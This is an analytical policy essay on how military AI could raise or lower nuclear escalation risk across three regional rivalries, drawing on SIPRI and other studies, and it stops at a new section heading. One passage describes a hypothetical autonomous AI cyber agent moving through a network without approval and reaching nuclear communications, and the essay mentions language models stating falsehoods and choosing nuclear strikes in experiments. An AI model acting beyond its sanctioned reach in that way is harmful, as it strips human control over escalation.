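# AI and nuclear risk in East Asia, the Euro-Atlantic and South Asia

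## Nuclear deterrence, the three regions and the kinds of AI involved

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify targets in satellite images, sort intelligence reports and steer uncrewed vehicles. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The study of AI and nuclear risk is mainly about whether military AI makes nuclear war between rivals more or less likely. Few scholars of nuclear strategy wrote about AI before 2017, and Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, found much of the early work abstract and Western in outlook. They started instead from the hypothesis that AI's effect on nuclear risk would differ by region.

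Most of the rivalries at issue are in three regions. In East Asia, the United States faces China and North Korea. In the Euro-Atlantic area, Russia faces NATO, the alliance of North American and European states. In South Asia, India faces Pakistan. Each of these pairs is a nuclear dyad, meaning two nuclear-armed states, or a state and a nuclear-armed alliance, that plan against each other. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, is outside all three regions.

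### How deterrence works, and how it can fail

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. For example, country A could destroy country B's capital but does not, because B would destroy A's capital in return.

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if some of the defender's weapons would survive the attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States seek it by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find, or in hardened silos, which are hard to destroy. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times, so an enemy that destroyed every British base would still face the missiles on board. Kristensen and Korda (2026) judge in *World nuclear forces*, their annual survey for the Stockholm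 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the main reason nuclear-armed states keep rebuilding their arsenals.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. A simple example shows why it worries strategists. If two states each have ten single-warhead missiles in ten silos, an attacker must fire all ten to destroy every enemy silo, even if none misses, and has none left. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can in principle cover every silo, leaving the attacker with nine. Kristensen and Korda explain that leaders who expect to lose their silos this way may come under pressure to fire first. An attacker already knows where silos are but has difficulty finding submarines and mobile launchers, and much military AI is designed to find things.

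A state also needs a way to learn of an attack and order a response. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors and links used to inform, give and carry out a nuclear order. In the American and Russian systems, a satellite detects the heat of a launch, a ground radar independently confirms it, officers brief the leader, and an order goes out to the crews. Less is public about China's system. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) cites research for a US Air Force institute which concluded that a Chinese order would most likely pass from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, straight to the launch units. An enemy that cut such links could leave a state unable to use its nuclear weapons, even if the warheads were intact.

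Strategic stability has many definitions. Boulanin and colleagues use a narrow one, in which states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). Crisis stability is missing when each of two rivals believes that whoever fires first would destroy the other's missiles before they launch. Each then has a reason not to wait, even though neither wants a war. Arms race stability erodes more slowly, for example when one side builds missile defences and the other adds missiles to get past them. Both kinds of stability depend on what leaders believe about their own forces, so a rival's research programme can weaken stability before it has produced a working weapon.

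A crisis can escalate to nuclear use without any state deciding to start a nuclear war. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state crosses a rival's threshold without foreseeing it, and accidental escalation, which results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Inadvertent escalation is more likely where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, a condition known as entanglement. Russia's Iskander launcher, for example, fires short-range missiles with either type of warhead. An opponent who sees a launcher moving cannot tell which type it carries, and may destroy a nuclear weapon unintentionally by bombing it.

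### Who faces whom, and with what doctrine

The dispute most likely to bring the United States and China to war is over Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Washington arms Taiwan but leaves open whether it would fight for it. Korea is a separate dispute in the same region. The war of 1950–53 ended in an armistice without a peace treaty, and the United States remains allied with the South against the North, which has tested nuclear weapons since 2006. China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as "no first use", and it repeated the pledge in a white paper of November 2025. Outside analysts have asked how far China would keep to the pledge in a crisis, because it has built new missile silos and appears interested in being able to launch on warning of an attack.

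In Europe the dispute is over Russia's western borders and, since 2022, the full-scale war in Ukraine, which is not a NATO member but fights with weapons from NATO states. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, and Kristensen and Korda write that the new version appears to widen the circumstances in which it could use nuclear weapons. Russia faces three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France. The United States published a nuclear posture review in 2022 but not in 2025, so outsiders have to infer its current thinking partly from speeches. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, called for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage escalation in wars between great powers. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discussed his remark alongside President Macron's announcement in March of a larger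 French arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to help protect other European states.

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947, and each still claims land that the other holds. India's cabinet set out a no-first-use policy in 2003, though its defence minister said in 2019 that the future of the policy would depend on circumstances. Pakistan has the weaker conventional army and has always declined to make the same promise. Its position fits a general pattern in the research that SIPRI reviewed in its 2025 paper, in which a state that expects to lose a conventional war has more reason to keep the option of using nuclear weapons.

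| State | Region | Declared doctrine in one line |
|---|---|---|
| United States | East Asia, Euro-Atlantic | No pledge against first use; would consider use only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of allies and partners |
| Russia | Euro-Atlantic | Reserves first use, including against a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus |
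| China | East Asia, with a border in South Asia | No first use; no use or threat of use against states without nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | Euro-Atlantic | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies; deliberately vague about when and how |
| France | Euro-Atlantic | Defence of vital interests, which the president defines; since March 2026 also "forward deterrence" in Europe |
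| India | South Asia | No first use and massive retaliation, with an exception for attack by biological or chemical weapons |
| Pakistan | South Asia | No pledge against first use; nuclear weapons deter conventional as well as nuclear attack by India |
| North Korea | East Asia | A law of 2022 permits first use, including when the leadership judges an attack to be imminent |

Declarations of this kind are easy to make and abandon. They still count as evidence, because planners on the other side have to decide how much of them to believe.

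### The kinds of AI at issue

AI covers several kinds of technology. The oldest in military use is rule-based AI, which follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance and is not what most people now mean by the term. Both superpowers built it into their nuclear systems during the cold war, and early-warning networks still rely on it to recognise a missile launch, calculate the trajectory and pass the result to human operators for checking. It is predictable, but it performs badly in situations its programmers did not foresee. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a large set of examples and the training process fits a statistical model to them. The model then produces outputs for cases that were not among those examples.

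Classifying images and signals is the most established use of machine learning in this field. A trained model sorts satellite pictures, radar returns or underwater sound into categories, distinguishing a missile launcher from a truck, for example, or a submarine from a whale. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI, 2024) reports that Australia, Britain and the United States are studying how AI could speed up sonar processing to track Chinese submarines, and that India plans fifty surveillance satellites with AI on board. Of the kinds of AI involved, this one affects second-strike capability most directly, because it could help an adversary find forces that rely on hiding to survive.

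A decision-support system merges data from many sources, then ranks targets or suggests actions to a commander, who makes the final decision. This is risky because people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and there is no simple explanation of why a model with billions of parameters produced one recommendation rather than another.

Autonomous vehicles move and carry out tasks without continuous human control. Most are conventional aerial or underwater drones used for surveillance or strikes. The best-known exception is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that would reportedly steer itself once deployed.

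Language models, which are trained on very large bodies of text to produce text, arrived later. The US Department of Defense set up a task force in 2023 to explore how it could use them, and branches of the US military have tried them for summarising documents and for war games. The models also state falsehoods fluently, and the chief technology officer of the CIA advised treating the technology like a "crazy, drunk friend". These examples date from 2023 and 2024, and the models have improved greatly since. The shortage of training data on nuclear crises, which SIPRI pointed out at the time, is harder to fix because very few real crises have occurred.

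Cyber agents combine a language model with hacking tools, so they can probe a network, find a flaw and exploit it over many steps with little human direction. In one of SIPRI's scenarios from 2025, a state uses AI in a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were the target.

### AI in nuclear systems and AI around them

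The AI involved can be grouped by where it is used: in NC3, for instance in threat detection; in vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, such as Poseidon; or in conventional forces that can find, hit or blind nuclear ones. Popular discussion tends to start with a computer that launches the missiles. Governments have found that idea relatively easy to disavow, as Perry World House observes, but they have not formally committed to renouncing it.

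Secrecy is deepest around nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that many of these systems now use machine learning, but they assume its role is mainly in maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring rather than in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. They are well-informed outsiders, but nobody without a clearance can check this assumption. SIPRI concentrated in 2025 on AI in conventional forces, because those forces often share launchers, command posts or support systems with nuclear ones, and because few researchers had explored how such AI might affect escalation. For example, a drone that tracks submarines has no nuclear role and appears on no list of nuclear systems, but it can threaten a country's ability to launch a second strike if it tracks a submarine carrying nuclear weapons.

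The categories overlap. Boulanin and colleagues count early-warning, intelligence and surveillance systems as nuclear weapon systems when they serve the nuclear force. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles, so an upgrade to their software belongs in both categories.

### Why compare regions, and why they are not separate

AI can make deterrence more or less stable depending on who adopts it. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if a dominant power uses AI to improve its forces, it may further weaken a smaller rival's deterrent. If the smaller rival adopts AI successfully, the two may become more equally vulnerable, and so more stable. The claim that AI raises nuclear risk can therefore be tested only for a specific region and pair of opponents. The United States and China have unequal nuclear forces and are separated by an ocean. Russia and the United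 States are near-equals with decades of experience in managing their rivalry. India and Pakistan share a land border, so missiles would arrive sooner and leave less time to judge whether an alarm is real, though each country must also consider that fallout could drift back over its own people. NATO brings many governments into a crisis with Russia, while neither India nor Pakistan has a nuclear-armed ally pledged to fight for it.

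No method can fully separate the three regions for comparison, because they affect one another. The United States is a party in two of them and draws on one arsenal for both. Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American worry about China's build-up as main obstacles to extending New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, which expired in February 2026. China also matters in two regions, because India builds its longer-range missiles with China in mind and Pakistan has to take account of whatever India builds. A regional war can also involve a distant country, as in Ukraine, which SIPRI (2026), in the summary of its yearbook, lists among the interstate conflicts of 2025 as Russia and North Korea against Ukraine.

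### What the evidence can bear

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, but that record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of nuclear war between Russia and NATO had been 4 per cent since 1949, when the alliance was founded and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, there would still have been roughly a one in twenty chance of reaching 2026 without one. For India and Pakistan, counting from Pakistan's first test in 1998, a yearly chance of 10 per cent would give about the same odds of peace so far. This calculation treats every year as equally dangerous and independent of the last, which is certainly wrong, but better assumptions would not add data. The record is too limited to rank the regions by risk, let alone isolate AI's contribution.

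Researchers have to work from indirect evidence. Official documents show what governments are willing to be held to, but some governments publish much more than others. Saalman found the United States by far the most forthcoming about AI and nuclear weapons, China a distant second and Indian officials reluctant to discuss the subject. Counting official mentions would measure openness at least as much as use, so she relies on technical, media and industry reports to compare actual systems. Those sources cover the three states more evenly, but a manufacturer's brochure is weak evidence that a system works or has been fielded.

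Data on forces are more reliable because satellite images show silos and submarines, though not warheads. Kristensen and Korda raised their estimate of Russia's stockpile for January 2026 largely because they had reassessed the warheads assigned to its shorter-range forces, so a higher estimate may reflect new knowledge rather than new weapons. New START's data exchanges used to provide a check on the figures for long-range forces, but they stopped in 2023, three years before the treaty expired, when Russia suspended its participation and the United States withheld its data in response. Calculations of flight times, or of how long a hidden launcher would survive a search, can show the limits of what is physically possible, but their accuracy depends on the inputs, and the performance of the best sensors is secret.

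Real crises show how leaders choose under actual danger, but they are few, participants have reasons to shade their accounts, and observers can rarely tell whether AI changed a decision or was merely in use. Alliance records are similarly limited, because treaties and consultation rules show what allies promised rather than what they will do in a crisis. Researchers can create more cases at will through war games and scenario exercises. SIPRI, for example, brought together diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, for two days in Stockholm to work through three scenarios of AI and nuclear escalation. Researchers can use such an exercise to find a route to war that nobody had thought of, but they cannot tell from it how often real leaders would take that route, since the players know that no one will die. Votes and joint statements at the United Nations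 or between governments are public and dated, so they are easy to compare across regions, but a state can promise human control over nuclear weapons without letting anyone inspect its software.

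## How AI could raise or lower nuclear risk in theory

Most accounts of how AI could help cause a nuclear war involve one of five mechanisms. A state may fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Leaders may have less time to decide and rely too heavily on software. A warning system may raise a false alarm. An attack on conventional equipment may cripple a nuclear force that depends on it. Forged video or audio may mislead people in a crisis. All five existed in some form before machine learning, so the dispute is over whether AI makes them more likely, and between which rivals.

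### Fear of losing the second strike

Suppose country A relies on a few dozen mobile missiles, and its stronger rival B invests in image-recognition software, long-range drones and accurate conventional missiles. A's planners cannot inspect B's software, so they have to guess how many launchers B could find in ten years, and cautious planners guess high. If the guess leaves A with too few surviving missiles, A has to act now, because new forces take years to build. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a state in A's position might rush to develop its own AI, build more nuclear weapons, drop a restrictive doctrine such as no first use, put its weapons on higher alert, or automate its launch procedure. B then faces an opponent with more weapons at higher readiness, and has more reason to strike early in a crisis.

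All of this can happen even if B's system does not work. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), the Indian nuclear scholar Manpreet Sethi lists both real threats to second-strike forces and inflated perceptions of strategic advantage among the dangers. Sethi describes the underlying fear as one of a "splendid first strike", after which the attacker need not worry about retaliation. Software adds to that fear because outsiders cannot see it. A satellite can photograph a new silo, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one look the same from the air. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a worried state may turn to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. This removes the need for its missiles to survive an attack but makes the state completely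 dependent on its warning system being right.

The strength of this mechanism depends on the size and variety of the weaker side's arsenal. In its 2025 paper on escalation, SIPRI expects key parts of the most advanced states' retaliatory forces to survive in the near term, because an attacker that finds hardened and scattered targets still needs enough weapons to destroy them. It considers the smaller and less varied forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea more exposed. It also thinks worry about American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. By this reasoning, the fear should be weakest between the United States and Russia, strongest in North Korea and Pakistan, and somewhere in between in China.

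### Shorter decisions and automation bias

Armed forces buy AI to act faster than an opponent. The opponent speeds up in turn, so commanders on both sides have less time to decide and leave more of the checking to machines. AI meant to make decisions better informed can therefore make them hastier, which Boulanin and colleagues call a paradox.

Automation bias is not the only mistake people make when supervising automated systems. Operators can also trust a system too little. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing. Operators can also lose track of what a system is doing and fail to catch up when something goes wrong. Boulanin and colleagues blame this problem for two incidents in Iraq in 2003 in which American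 Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces. Requiring a "human in the loop" would not have prevented any of these incidents, because a human was in the loop each time.

Decision-support systems create the same problem in headquarters. SIPRI divides them by function into descriptive systems, which organise data into a picture of the situation; predictive systems, which anticipate events; and prescriptive systems, which recommend actions. Even a descriptive system can push a commander towards escalation through which information it shows most prominently. Prediction works well for things that obey physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but badly for the other side's intentions, which are what leaders most need to know in a nuclear crisis.

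Alert status matters most here. Russia and the United States can launch some of their weapons within minutes, so a hasty judgement could have immediate effects. China and India have typically stored warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, which delays any launch, though Boulanin and colleagues noted reports that China, India and Pakistan were moving away from this practice as they put missiles on submarines. Missile flight times are shortest between India and Pakistan, which partly offsets the benefit of that delay. *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, attributes the danger there to conventional forces, where AI changes the speed of weapons and the time for decisions without involving nuclear launch systems.

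The risk also depends on how many people must agree to a nuclear strike. SIPRI says that one leader can order a strike in France, Russia and the United States, but that China may require a collective decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in an online magazine, says that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has this authority in China. If that is right, a misleading briefing would need to convince only one person in Beijing, as in Washington and Moscow.

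### False alarms

Because nuclear attacks are so rare, an alarm from even a very accurate sensor may well be false. A hypothetical sensor might detect 99 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm on one peaceful day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If the chance of an attack on any given day were one in a million, there would be about 1,000 attacks in a billion days, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 990 of its roughly 10,990 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

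Now suppose that leaders are in a crisis and put the chance of an attack that day at one in 1,000. A billion days of that kind would include a million attacks. The sensor would catch 990,000 and would still give about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would now be 99 per cent likely to be real. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

chance that an alarm is real = (h × p) ÷ (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Here h is the share of attacks the sensor detects, f is its false alarm rate on peaceful days, and p is the probability of an attack, estimated before seeing the sensor's reading.

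Only p differs between the two cases, and nobody can measure it, because no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear weapons. In practice, leaders' estimates of p depend on how frightened they are. If they believe p is one in 1,000 when it is still one in a million, they will be 99 per cent sure of alarms that are false ten times out of eleven.

AI can raise or lower these numbers. A better classifier that cut false alarms tenfold would raise the peacetime figure from 9 to about 50 per cent. In the crisis, it would raise the leaders' confidence only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, though they would face a tenth as many false alarms. But AI can also raise p, for instance when a predictive system detects apparent enemy preparations for a strike.

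A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If two such sensors both raise an alarm, the chance that the attack is real exceeds 99.9 per cent even when p is one in a million. But if the sensors share training data, and as a result the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance drops to about 16 per cent, which is hardly better than with one sensor.

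The best-known real case occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. A Soviet leader might well have set p high that month, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov reasoned that a real American first strike would not begin with five missiles, and he did not report the warning as an attack. No missiles came, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket flames.

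SIPRI cites Petrov as evidence that human judgement matters, because current AI cannot doubt its own output as he doubted the satellite warning. The incident shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but it is poor evidence of how often people would, since it is a single case and another officer might have followed the procedure that night.

Experts at SIPRI workshops in Stockholm and New York disagreed about how a machine-learning version of the incident would turn out. Some thought that operators would trust the new system more because it made fewer mistakes, and would therefore check it less. A Russian participant replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert do not launch on a warning from one system or one type of system. As the calculation shows, his answer is sound as long as the systems fail for different reasons. Boulanin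 and colleagues infer that such states would probably combine warning systems with different algorithms and different training data.

A false alarm of this kind can lead to a launch only if a state has a warning system and weapons ready to fire as soon as an attack is detected. The risk is therefore greatest between Russia and the United States. India and Pakistan reportedly had neither in 2020, so the experts thought a Petrov incident there was unlikely outside a deep crisis. China would be closer to the Russian and American position if it adopted launch on warning. Participants repeatedly named North Korea as the state most likely to put machine learning into a warning system before the technology was reliable.

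### Entanglement and intrusions that nobody can attribute in time

AI makes entanglement more dangerous partly by making conventional weapons better at reaching the equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share. Cyber intrusion is a further difficulty because the victim may not know who is attacking or why.

In a hypothetical case, state B sends an AI agent into state A's military network to copy air-defence plans. The agent moves between servers faster than a human team could, without anyone approving each step. One of those servers also carries messages for A's nuclear forces. A's security staff find the intruder during a crisis. Programs that steal data and programs that cut communications links both begin by gaining access, so at first the staff cannot tell which kind they have found. They also cannot tell who sent it. Investigators may need weeks to attribute an intrusion, but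 a government that detects incoming missiles has traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to respond, according to an estimate in AI Frontiers. If A's leaders suspect that B is cutting their links ahead of a missile attack, they can wait and perhaps lose the ability to retaliate, or they can act on a guess by raising their readiness or even firing.

Nobody has published a case of this happening, and several things would have to go wrong together, but AI could make each of them more likely. With AI, more states can run sophisticated intrusions, and a state that launches an autonomous agent has less control over where it goes. SIPRI points out that AI gives technologically limited states, including some without nuclear weapons, new means of disrupting an adversary's nuclear command, so a victim has more suspects to rule out. Governments can isolate their most sensitive networks from the internet,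 but this does not fully protect them. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a North Korean cyber group known as Unit 91 specialises in isolated networks in South Korea. AI also helps defenders, and North Korean researchers have published work on detecting intrusions with neural networks.

The danger is greatest where nuclear and conventional forces share the most equipment and the victim already expects an attack on its command system. East Asia fits both conditions well. A Chinese expert at SIPRI's New York workshop thought a deliberate American attack on China's nuclear forces unlikely but considered escalatory cyberattacks by either side a separate problem. In the Euro-Atlantic, both arsenals are on high alert, which leaves the least time to investigate. In South Asia, stored warheads would allow more time, but India could find it harder to identify an attacker because it would have to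 consider China as well as Pakistan.

### Fabricated media in a crisis

Boulanin and colleagues discuss a scenario in which forged footage persuades Americans that chemical or biological weapons have killed US soldiers in Syria. The public and the press begin to ask whether the president will retaliate with nuclear weapons. More forgeries show American nuclear forces going on high alert. Other nuclear-armed states see these forgeries and raise their own alert levels as a precaution. American satellites then observe these real preparations, so the crisis no longer depends on the forgeries.

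The experts doubted that a forgery alone could lead to nuclear use, because intelligence services would eventually expose it. They also thought that a convincing campaign would take skills and data that few non-state groups had. The first point still seems reasonable, but the second dates from 2020 and looks outdated. AI Frontiers reports that deepfakes have since misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Even if a forgery alone would not prompt a launch, it could make an attack seem more likely, and leaders might then believe a false alarm.

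Conditions in South Asia make this mechanism strong. Armed groups such as Jaish-e-Mohammed reportedly benefit from tension between India and Pakistan, and the two governments have little time to check a claim before their publics demand a response. The workshop participants most worried about disinformation came from these two countries. They expected some nuclear-armed states to be less prepared for it than others, and pointed out that a forgery can start a crisis even if only one state believes it. Since the workshop, the fighting of May 2025 has produced actual examples of forgeries to study.

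### The case that AI makes nuclear war less likely

Several of the same technologies could make deterrence safer. Boulanin and colleagues list the benefits that optimists expect. Better sensors and faster analysis could give leaders a more accurate picture and more time to think. AI could find faults in equipment before they cause accidents, and protect command networks against intruders. It could help a state build launchers that are harder to destroy, which would give the state less reason to fire early. Officials could rehearse crises in more realistic simulations. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, built an online game called SIGNAL to study how players with different weapons behave as a conflict escalates.

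Support for giving machines a larger role has been notable in East Asia. The East Asian volume of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019) collects essays by experts from China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Saalman writes that the East Asian experts stressed the advantages of machines that decide by objective criteria, avoid human error and tell real threats from false ones faster. The argument appeals most to a state with weak early warning, a small arsenal and a fear that an enemy could disarm it before its officers had reacted. Many contributors saw AI as a way for such a state to catch up with stronger ones. If China could be sure of detecting an attack and surviving it, Chinese leaders would have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. The Chinese contributors also saw risks. Cai Cuihong's chapter lists escalatory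 behaviour and a "psychological anxiety effect" among the ways AI could affect strategic stability.

The weak point of this argument is its reliance on "objective criteria", because people have to choose the criteria and no country has data on how a nuclear attack between two nuclear-armed states begins. Saalman expects designers to fill the gap with national assumptions. American planners believed that Russia would use a nuclear weapon early to end a war on its own terms, and that belief seems to have influenced the US decision in 2018 to seek more low-yield weapons. A warning system trained on the same belief would tend to classify ambiguous Russian movements as signs of early nuclear use, and its output would look like independent confirmation of the belief.

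The case for AI in verification is stronger, because inspectors usually have time to check the results. Software that sorts satellite images could allow many more organisations to look for undeclared nuclear sites, and the body that monitors the nuclear test ban has worked on using machine learning to analyse seismic signals. Good training data are scarce, a cheating state may try to fool the software, and a government is unlikely to accept an accusation that nobody can explain. But of the benefits optimists cite, this one carries the least risk if the technology fails, because inspectors can re-examine the evidence after a false alarm.

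Whether better warning gives leaders more time depends on how governments use the minutes gained. AI that detects a launch two minutes sooner lowers the risk if the leader uses those minutes to wait for a second sensor, but not if planners build them into a faster launch procedure.

### The sceptics and the reply

Some analysts think that the whole discussion overstates AI's likely role. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear use. Engineers do not know how to guarantee that such a system would resist every enemy attempt to feed it false data, and it would have no nuclear wars to learn from. The commentary's main argument is that political leaders will not hand over such a decision. A US president would not let software choose even a Supreme Court judge, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Armed forces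 also have little need for such a system. They want AI to find moving targets in a fast conventional war, but they choose most nuclear targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals found none for nuclear decisions.

This argument is persuasive about delegation, with two reservations. First, the procurement study covers only published requests, and an army is unlikely to publish requests for its most secret projects. Second, the Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system that partly automated retaliation in case an attack killed the leadership, so fear of losing the ability to strike back has pushed at least one government some way towards delegation.

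Boulanin and colleagues agreed with much of the sceptics' view. They found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and considered geopolitical tension, poor communication and unclear signals at least as important. Participants in their workshops also doubted that any state would start a nuclear war because an algorithm predicted an enemy attack. They expected leaders to want human intelligence or a detected launch first.

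The counterargument is that people start wars partly because of what they believe and how long they have to think, and AI can affect both. The AI Frontiers commentary itself makes this argument in its second half, where it discusses arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Governments describe AI as a race with one winner, so a small lead can look like a final defeat to the side that is behind. Each side also struggles to estimate the other's strength. In the 1950s Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Neither existed, but both beliefs contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Manoeuvring missiles can arrive with less warning than older ones, which would leave less time to decide how to respond.

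Both sides therefore agree that a person would give the order. They disagree about how much a leader would know about software's part in preparing the briefing. The sceptics assume that a leader will know when advice comes from a machine and will feel free to ignore it. SIPRI is concerned about the earlier stages, where analysts may use AI to choose which reports to read and how to describe an enemy's movements. By the time the assessment reaches the leader, it may look like the staff's own work. The experiments that prompted the AI Frontiers commentary, in which language models choose nuclear strikes, do not resolve this disagreement because the model plays the leader in most of them.

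### Grading the risk of a particular use

Two frameworks from 2025 try to sort dangerous uses of AI from harmless ones. *Averting AI Armageddon*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers the United States, China and Russia. It grades each use by the role of humans, how far the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. A program that predicts when a missile silo's pumps will need repair scores low for risk on all three, because engineers check it, other inspections back it up, and it doesn't help anyone attack. A program that finds mobile launchers and sends their positions straight to a conventional missile unit scores high on at least two.

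SIPRI begins with two uses of AI outside nuclear systems: decision support, and autonomy in weapons that could attack nuclear forces. It then asks where a state would use them. In this framework, the same software can be more dangerous in one region than in another. Applying the framework's main factors to the three regions gives mixed results.

| Factor | United States and China | Russia and NATO | India and Pakistan |
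|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | US missiles ready within minutes; China typically stores warheads apart | Russian and US missiles ready within minutes | Neither side on permanent alert |
| First use | Only China renounces it | Neither side renounces it | Only India renounces it |
| Distance | An ocean apart | Russia borders NATO members | Shared land border |
| Nuclear arsenals | US arsenal much larger | Russia and the US near-equal | Both small |
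| Allies | Japan and South Korea rely on US protection | Many NATO governments; Belarus on Russia's side | No nuclear-armed ally pledged to fight for either |

No region is worst on every factor. Neither framework includes weights for its factors, so an analyst can use them to find a region's weak points but not to calculate a score.

### What experts from the three regions predicted in 2019 and 2020

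The idea that AI would affect each region differently comes largely from a two-year SIPRI project that ended in June 2020. The institute held regional workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo, then a cross-regional one in New York. Participants and contributors came from 19 countries, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States. The regional workshops led to three volumes under the shared title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which were followed by the final report by Boulanin and colleagues.

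Boulanin edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, with 14 experts from universities, think tanks and United Nations bodies. The main fears in this part of the project are of false alarms and of states putting unreliable AI into nuclear systems too early. Participants also worked through a scenario in which Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object. Russia puts its forces on alert, and the United States sees this and does the same. The object is an underwater drone that a non-nuclear ally of the United States has lost control of without telling anyone.

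SIPRI held the September 2018 Beijing meeting with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Participants came from China, Japan and South Korea, with others from India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The main fear in Saalman's volume is that a stronger state will use AI to disarm a weaker one or destroy its command, followed by the fear of ending up among the "have-nots". One expert thought that American advances had not yet had a major effect on China's no-first-use policy, but warned that states would have to respond if AI delayed their second strike until it became a "third strike", too late to count as retaliation.

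The Colombo workshop took place on 25 and 26 February 2019. On its second day, Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan after a suicide attack in Kashmir. The South Asian volume, edited by Topychkanov (2020), had contributors from India, Pakistan, Russia, Sri Lanka and the Netherlands. They feared that AI would undermine confidence in second-strike forces and encourage more aggressive postures. They did not expect it to cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, because India had made only modest progress with military AI and Pakistan's progress was even less visible. This forecast calls for some caution because, as Topychkanov notes, Indian and Pakistani researchers generally avoid studying how their own countries might use nuclear weapons, since such work may seem to expose weaknesses.

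According to the final report, AI's effect on nuclear risk in each region should depend on the size and sophistication of nuclear and conventional arsenals, how quickly states adopt technology, geography, political tension, the degree of technological equality, and the maturity of the relationship between the rivals. These factors and the workshop discussions lead to several predictions that later events can test.

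| Prediction from the SIPRI project | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI destabilises unequal rivalries most, and may steady equal ones | Sharper nuclear reactions to AI between Russia and the US than in East Asia |
| States react to a rival's AI before it works | Nuclear postures that change only after a rival fields a proven system |
| In the Euro-Atlantic area, underwater drones are a likelier source of escalation than aerial ones | Aerial drones causing the more serious nuclear alarms |
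| In East Asia, losing or seizing an unmanned vehicle costs less politically than losing a manned one, so such incidents stay limited | A drone incident that leads either side to raise its nuclear alert |
| In South Asia, mistaken reactions to drones become dangerous only if both sides have armed drones and a conflict has already escalated far | A nuclear alert that begins with a drone incident early in a crisis |
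| AI alone does not trigger nuclear use; a deep political crisis has to come first | An AI failure that brings states close to nuclear use in a calm period |

Boulanin and colleagues also wrongly predicted that armed forces would take many years, if not decades, to turn the latest advances in machine learning and autonomy into real capabilities. By June 2025, SIPRI was citing Ukrainian strikes with AI-enabled drones on Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. The error weakens any reassurance that depended on the technology being scarce, such as the view that India and Pakistan had too few armed drones to misread each other's. It does not weaken the claim that nuclear use would require a political crisis first.

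## What official documents and surveys show about AI in each state's forces

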